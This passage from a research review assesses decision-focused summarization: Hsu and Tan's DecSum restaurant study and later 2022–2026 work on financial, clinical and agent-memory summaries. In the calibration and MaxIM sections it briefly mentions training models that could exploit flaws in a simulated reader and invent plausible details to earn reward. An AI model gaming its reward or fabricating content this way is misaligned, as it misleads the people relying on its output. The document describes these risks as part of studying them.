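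Hsu and Tan also report that some individuals did very well with DecSum. Three scored 90%, which nobody reached with another method, and 31 reached 60%, compared with 27 for Random. These counts add little to the averages. If all 60 DecSum readers had the same 54.7% chance of being right on each pair, about 30 of them would reach 60%.

### Why people gained so little

The difference between DecSum and Random is much smaller than the difference between people and the model. Given the same DecSum summaries, the model chose correctly on 85.5% of pairs and people on 54.7%.

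Part of the explanation is that DecSum fits its summaries to quirks of the model. When Hsu and Tan joined the chosen sentences in the order they were selected instead of the order of the reviews, the model's accuracy on the study pairs fell from 85.5% to 75.0%, and the squared difference between its summary and full-text forecasts rose from 0.0005 to 0.028. A person would probably draw a similar conclusion from either order. Some of the match between the two forecasts therefore depends on sentence order, which is of no use to a reader.

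Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a more extreme example in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input for as long as its answer stayed the same. They cut one question, about what Nikola Tesla spent a backer's money on, to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and with more confidence than before. When people had to answer questions shortened in this way, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. DecSum also searches for text that preserves a model's output, but it is less prone to this problem because it keeps whole sentences and doesn't optimize faithfulness alone.

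Some of DecSum's choices seem to suit the model better than the reader. Three of the five sentences it selected for the Jimmy John's sandwich shop were "Freaky fast!" and two thank-yous to the restaurant. The model can score these as favourable, but a person learns little from them. For the same shop, Integrated Gradients selected "Food was great but employees were disgusting", which explains the problem much better.

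For a pub and a café in Las Vegas, DecSum's summary might even have misled people. It described the pub through a complaint about its location and a customer who would not return unless their parents were paying, and the café through bland remarks about seating, waffles and nearby restaurants. Many readers would presumably pick the café, but the pub ended up with the higher rating.

But the order effect and the odd choices can't explain most of the gap. Even with the sentences reordered, the model was about 20 points more accurate than people. It also got 66% of pairs right from PreSumm's summaries, which are not fitted to it, while people were at chance with them. The model had learned how early reviews relate to later ratings from about 11,600 restaurants, while participants had seen only one example pair, and DecSum's summaries don't convey what the model learned.

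Participants' comments suggest that one relied instead on the overall tone of the reviews, while another tried to judge whether a problem was "an ongoing issue" or a one-off. The second approach is sensible, but DecSum's penalty on repetition makes it harder. If six reviewers complain about cold food, the summary will tend to include one complaint, which will look the same as a complaint that only one person made. The representativeness term preserves some of this information by keeping the balance of praise and criticism, but two to five sentences can convey that balance only roughly. The human study tested only the version with all three losses, so it didn't measure whether either term helped or hurt readers.

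Hsu and Tan also found that, in general, participants' ratings of how useful the summaries were did not correlate with their performance. Sixteen participants strongly agreed that Integrated Gradients summaries were useful for deciding which restaurant would do better, compared with 12 for DecSum, even though readers of Integrated Gradients summaries had the lowest accuracy.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues reported a similar mismatch in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Participants judged the fat content of meals in photographs with advice from a simulated AI system. They preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients, but they were better at noticing the system's mistakes when the explanation showed photographs of similar meals.

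### Showing the forecast instead

An obvious objection is that people would have done far better by copying the model's answer, which was right for 85.5% of the study pairs. DecSum has to compute the full-text forecast before it can choose any sentences, so showing it would require no extra computation. In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, showing the model's label raised accuracy much more than highlighting words did, which suggests that people would use the forecast.

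Hsu and Tan reply that their goal is to support people as final decision makers, rather than to get the highest accuracy from a model, in fields such as medicine and criminal justice where they expect a person to remain in charge. Lai and Tan had made the legal argument for this by citing a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a computer-generated risk score should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. They also saw a trade-off in showing people a model's prediction, which makes them more accurate but reduces their role in the decision.

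This is a good reason not to let the model decide, but a weaker reason to hide its forecast, since a doctor can see a risk estimate and still overrule it. Hiding the forecast makes more sense if people who form their own view from the summary catch errors they would otherwise have accepted. People's results on the 29 of 200 pairs that the model got wrong could have offered some evidence on this, but Hsu and Tan did not report them separately. There is some reason to doubt that people would catch these errors, because DecSum chooses sentences that reproduce the model's forecast even when it is wrong.

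As a partial compromise, Hsu and Tan suggest that future work could use an interactive display to show how the model scores every sentence in the reviews and let readers explore beyond the fixed summary. Readers would then see much of the model's assessment and could check whether a complaint, such as cold soup, was a one-off.

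## Judging language-model text by the decisions it leads to, 2022 to 2026

Language models can now write a fluent summary of almost any text, which makes it more important to know whether these summaries help anyone make decisions. Several research groups have started to judge generated text by the forecasts or decisions it leads to, though most do not cite Hsu and Tan. In much of this work, the reader is also a language model.

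DecSum is one of three parts of Hsu's doctoral thesis. The other two are about predicting doctors' fatigue from their notes and organizing studies for literature reviews. Tan's University of Chicago profile, which lists awards up to 2023, presents decision-focused summarization as one way that "humans and AI can complement each other".

### Different tasks need different summaries

*Is Summary Useful or Not?* brought back task-based testing with people in 2023. Twenty graduate students answered questions about news articles, assigned topic tags to them or judged how similar two articles were. They worked from full articles, human-written summaries or summaries by eight automatic systems, none of which had information about the task.

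Summaries cut the time people needed by 42% to 62%. Tagging was about as accurate with summaries (88%) as with full articles (89%). For questions about details in the full articles, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 51% to 24% when people used summaries. GPT-3's summaries, which tended to be general, ranked second to human-written ones for tagging but second to last for question answering. ROUGE scores had correlations of about 0.9 with how well each system's summaries supported question answering, but only 0.2 to 0.6 with how well they supported tagging.

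These results support Hsu and Tan's premise that a summary can be good for one purpose and poor for another. They don't show how to help people forecast, because readers could find every answer in the article.

### Rewarding a model for its reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned a similar criterion into a training method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, without citing Hsu and Tan. They wanted language models to express the right amount of doubt. A doctor may give the wrong treatment if a model states a mistaken diagnosis as fact, but has a reason to consider alternatives if the model gives that diagnosis a 60% chance.

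In their setup, a model writes a paragraph $z$ on some topic. A reader then gets a related question $x$ and uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. If the correct answer is $y$, the model receives the reward

$$\log f(x,z)_y,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability the reader gave to that answer. This reward makes overconfidence costly. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the model favors is right 60% of the time. If the paragraph leads the reader to a 60–40 forecast, the average reward is $0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.4\approx-0.67$. If it leads the reader to 90–10, the average falls to about $-0.98$. The average is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities.

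DecSum's $f$, trained on restaurants' later ratings, may respond to text very differently from a person. Band and colleagues instead prompted a large language model to act as the reader and to ignore any prior knowledge of the answer. They then trained smaller models to imitate this simulated reader, one to list the answers a paragraph suggests and another to give each answer a probability. While training the writing model, they penalized it for moving too far from its starting point, to make it less likely to exploit mistakes in the imitation.

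A DecSum summary is meant to lead the model to the same forecast as the full text, while Band and colleagues reward forecasts that give a high probability to the correct answer.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia questions. Human and simulated readers of its paragraphs made significantly better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs by a similar model trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies.

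People's forecasts agreed closely with the simulated reader's. In the 2021 restaurant study, by contrast, the model did far better than people given the same summaries. But the task was much easier this time, because the trained model often states a probability outright, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence", and the reader only has to copy it. In effect, Band and colleagues showed people the model's forecast, which Hsu and Tan had deliberately withheld. They also told people to ignore their own knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether people could have improved on the model's forecasts.

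### Trading on market digests

Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, cite Hsu and Tan but wrongly describe the 2021 paper as healthcare work about whether summaries support correct clinical actions. Their study judged digests of the Taiwanese stock market by the trades readers made after reading them. They collected 30 days of morning briefs and closing reports from professional financial news channels. The briefs summarize the previous day and overnight news, and the reports analyse the day's trading. They then had GPT-4o write alternative versions, one covering the stocks with the most notable trading figures and another covering the companies the journalists had mentioned.

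Three experienced investors and three language models picked any stocks they expected to rise or fall by the market's close. For closing reports, the deadline was the next morning's opening. The table gives the percentage of their trades that were correct.

| Reader | Morning: journalist | Morning: GPT-4o, active stocks | Morning: GPT-4o, journalist's stocks | Closing: journalist | Closing: GPT-4o, active stocks | Closing: GPT-4o, journalist's stocks |
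|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 39.6 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Investor B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 53.5 |
| Investor C | 34.4 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.9 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 55.2 |

A trade counted as correct only if the price moved by more than about half a percent in the predicted direction. Choosing at random between buying and selling would therefore score below 50%, but Huang and colleagues don't say by how much. They also report in their abstract that human–model teams outperformed either alone when the teams had richer commentary, but they include no team results in their tables.

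All three people did better with either of GPT-4o's morning briefs than with the journalists'. Readers chose their own trades, so the higher accuracy might come partly from attempting fewer and easier predictions. The models averaged about 17 trades on a journalist's morning brief and 5 on GPT-4o's brief about active stocks.

With closing reports, people mostly did better with GPT-4o's text, while all three models did best with the journalists'. Three people are too few to establish a general difference, and Investor C's 75% strongly affects the human average. But the result raises a doubt about Huang and colleagues' proposal to use language models as standard evaluators because they are more consistent than people, since evaluation by the models would have favored the journalists' closing reports, which people mostly did worse with.

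The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could have included news of what happened after the digests were written. The example digest in the paper appears to date from June 2020, years before these models were released.

### When a summary drops the caveats

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether a summary leads to the same investment judgment as its source, which they call information fidelity. This is close to Hsu and Tan's decision faithfulness, although they do not cite Hsu and Tan.

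Lee and colleagues used documents from large American companies: 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Language models summarized each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read the source and the summary three times and gave probabilities that the outlook was negative, neutral or positive. The researchers counted a flip when the most likely judgment differed between the source and the summary.

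| Text given to the judging model | Flips, filings | Flips, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary combining two models' work | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary written with instructions to keep caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Better supported of two caveat-keeping summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first row shows how often a judging model changed its answer when given the same text again. Ordinary summaries of filings changed the judgment more than four times as often as this repetition did. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same judgment only about 75% of the time.

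Lee and colleagues broke the filings into individual facts to find out what the ordinary summaries left out. They separated headline results from context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting bad news. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in those summaries. In one call, for example, Lockheed Martin's managers described a missile-defence opportunity as fluid and not yet quantifiable. A summary that mentioned the opportunity without this qualification would be accurate but too optimistic.

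Lee and colleagues then added missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a judgment. For filings, restoring context reversed 37% of the flips, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The difference suggests that the loss of context explains perhaps a fifth of the flips.

In their most elaborate remedy, shown in the last row of the table, two models each write a summary that keeps caveats. Where the summaries disagree, an agent checks them against the source and picks the better supported one. This was not significantly better than telling one model to keep caveats. All the remedies left the flip rate well above the rate for rereading.

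Keeping only the source's own words does not prevent the problem. Lee and colleagues also tried programs that shorten a document by deleting less informative words, and these changed 41% to 60% of judgments. DecSum should be safer because it copies whole sentences and checks their combined effect on the forecast, but it could still leave out a sentence that contains an important caveat.

The main experiments used no human analysts, and they measured whether the judgment from a summary matched the judgment from its source, not whether it was right. A matching judgment can still be wrong. In a commercial stock-forecasting product, Lee and colleagues measured how closely the predicted ranking of stocks matched their actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from their checked summaries scored 8.3% better than those from the full documents and 23.8% better than those from ordinary summaries.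 They published only these relative gains. If a summary can support better forecasts than its source, matching the source's judgment is not always the best goal.

### Training a summarizer for a software agent

An AI agent may be unable to keep all of a long document or conversation in its working context. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summarizer to maintain a short memory for such an agent. In one of their tasks, the summarizer reads a research paper 500 tokens at a time and updates a memory of at most 500 tokens. A separate model then answers multiple-choice questions using only the memory. *MaxIM* doesn't cite Hsu and Tan either.

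Jeong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by relying on a summary instead of the full history. At each step, the summary may lack some of the history's information about the agent's task. The expected loss is at most a constant times the square root of the largest such gap. If nothing relevant is missing, the agent loses nothing, however much else the summary omits. In Hsu and Tan's example, leaving out the knee injury would not harm the doctor's decision if the injury has no bearing on cancer risk.

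The result provides a goal, but it is too loose to guarantee much in practice. The constant is $\sqrt2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. Jeong and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 in training, which makes the constant about $141R_{\max}$. But the loss cannot exceed $20R_{\max}$, because total rewards lie between $-10R_{\max}$ and $10R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if the missing information is below about 0.02 nats, or 3% of the information in a coin toss.

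To train the summarizer, they use another model, $q$, to measure how much the summary $z$ helps predict the correct answer $Y$:

$$\log q(Y\mid z)-\log q(Y\mid \text{no summary}).$$

This is much like Band and colleagues' reward, except that it subtracts what the model could predict without the summary.

If the summarizer can predict the answer from general knowledge, rewarding prediction alone can lead it to invent plausible details that point to that answer. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second reward for text that becomes more likely given the previous memory and the latest passage. Invented claims should receive little or none of this reward.

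DecSum avoids this problem because it only copies sentences, though its selection can still mislead.

Evidence that the second reward reduces invention is mixed. In simulated conversations, removing it raised the share of claims that contradicted the source from 4.3% to 6.5%. For research papers, removing it lowered that share from 1.1% to 0.6%. The results may differ because the conversation task leaves more room for invention, since the summarizer has to infer what the user wants. The second reward did improve the score on questions about papers, from 51.5% without it to 66.4% with the full method. The scoring gave no credit for declining to answer and deducted a third of a point for a wrong answer.

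The conversations also showed that a memory can be worse than none. A summarizer trained only on how accurately its final memory described the user scored 8.8 out of 10 for accuracy, close to the full method's 9.0. But an assistant using that summarizer's memory scored 0.30 points lower on satisfaction than one with no memory, while an assistant using the full method's memory scored only 0.05 points higher. GPT-4.1 assigned the satisfaction scores and another model played the user, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed a difference.

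### Studies that measure ratings, time or confidence

Other studies evaluate summaries meant for real decisions without measuring those decisions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven primary care doctors write 70 simulated patient records. Doctors and GPT-4 then summarized the important points for a clinician about to see the patient. Doctors rated their colleagues' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. The raters weren't told who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, which may have influenced their scores.

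The raters found that GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information but included more that was superfluous. They agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 92% of ratings of the doctors' summaries and 41% of ratings of GPT-4's. But the instructions didn't specify a decision, so the raters had to judge for themselves what was superfluous, and a detail that is irrelevant to one consultation could be essential to another.

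*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) studied a GPT-4 summarization tool in clinics at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Among 17 clinicians with complete data, the average time spent reviewing a patient's record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians reported errors in 13 of the 444 summaries on which they gave feedback. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking blood thinners. Five of the 22 clinicians in the trial said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary, so such an error could affect treatment, but the study did not track clinical decisions.

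The recent work closest to the Yelp task is *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (Mufti, Hammad and Rahman, 2026). Its system ranks product reviews for each user, and GPT-4 summarizes the top ones. Seventy students rated their satisfaction, the text's relevance and their confidence, and said whether they would buy the product. The study did not measure whether they made good choices.

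When ranking reviews, the system gives 60% of the weight to whether a review covers features the user cares about and 40% to whether its tone matches the user's own past reviews. Someone who usually writes enthusiastic reviews will therefore tend to see favourable ones first, and a serious complaint may not reach the summary. DecSum's representativeness term is meant to prevent this kind of imbalance. Users might well be more satisfied with reviews that sound like their own, but in Hsu and Tan's study, people's ratings of usefulness did not correspond to how accurately they chose.
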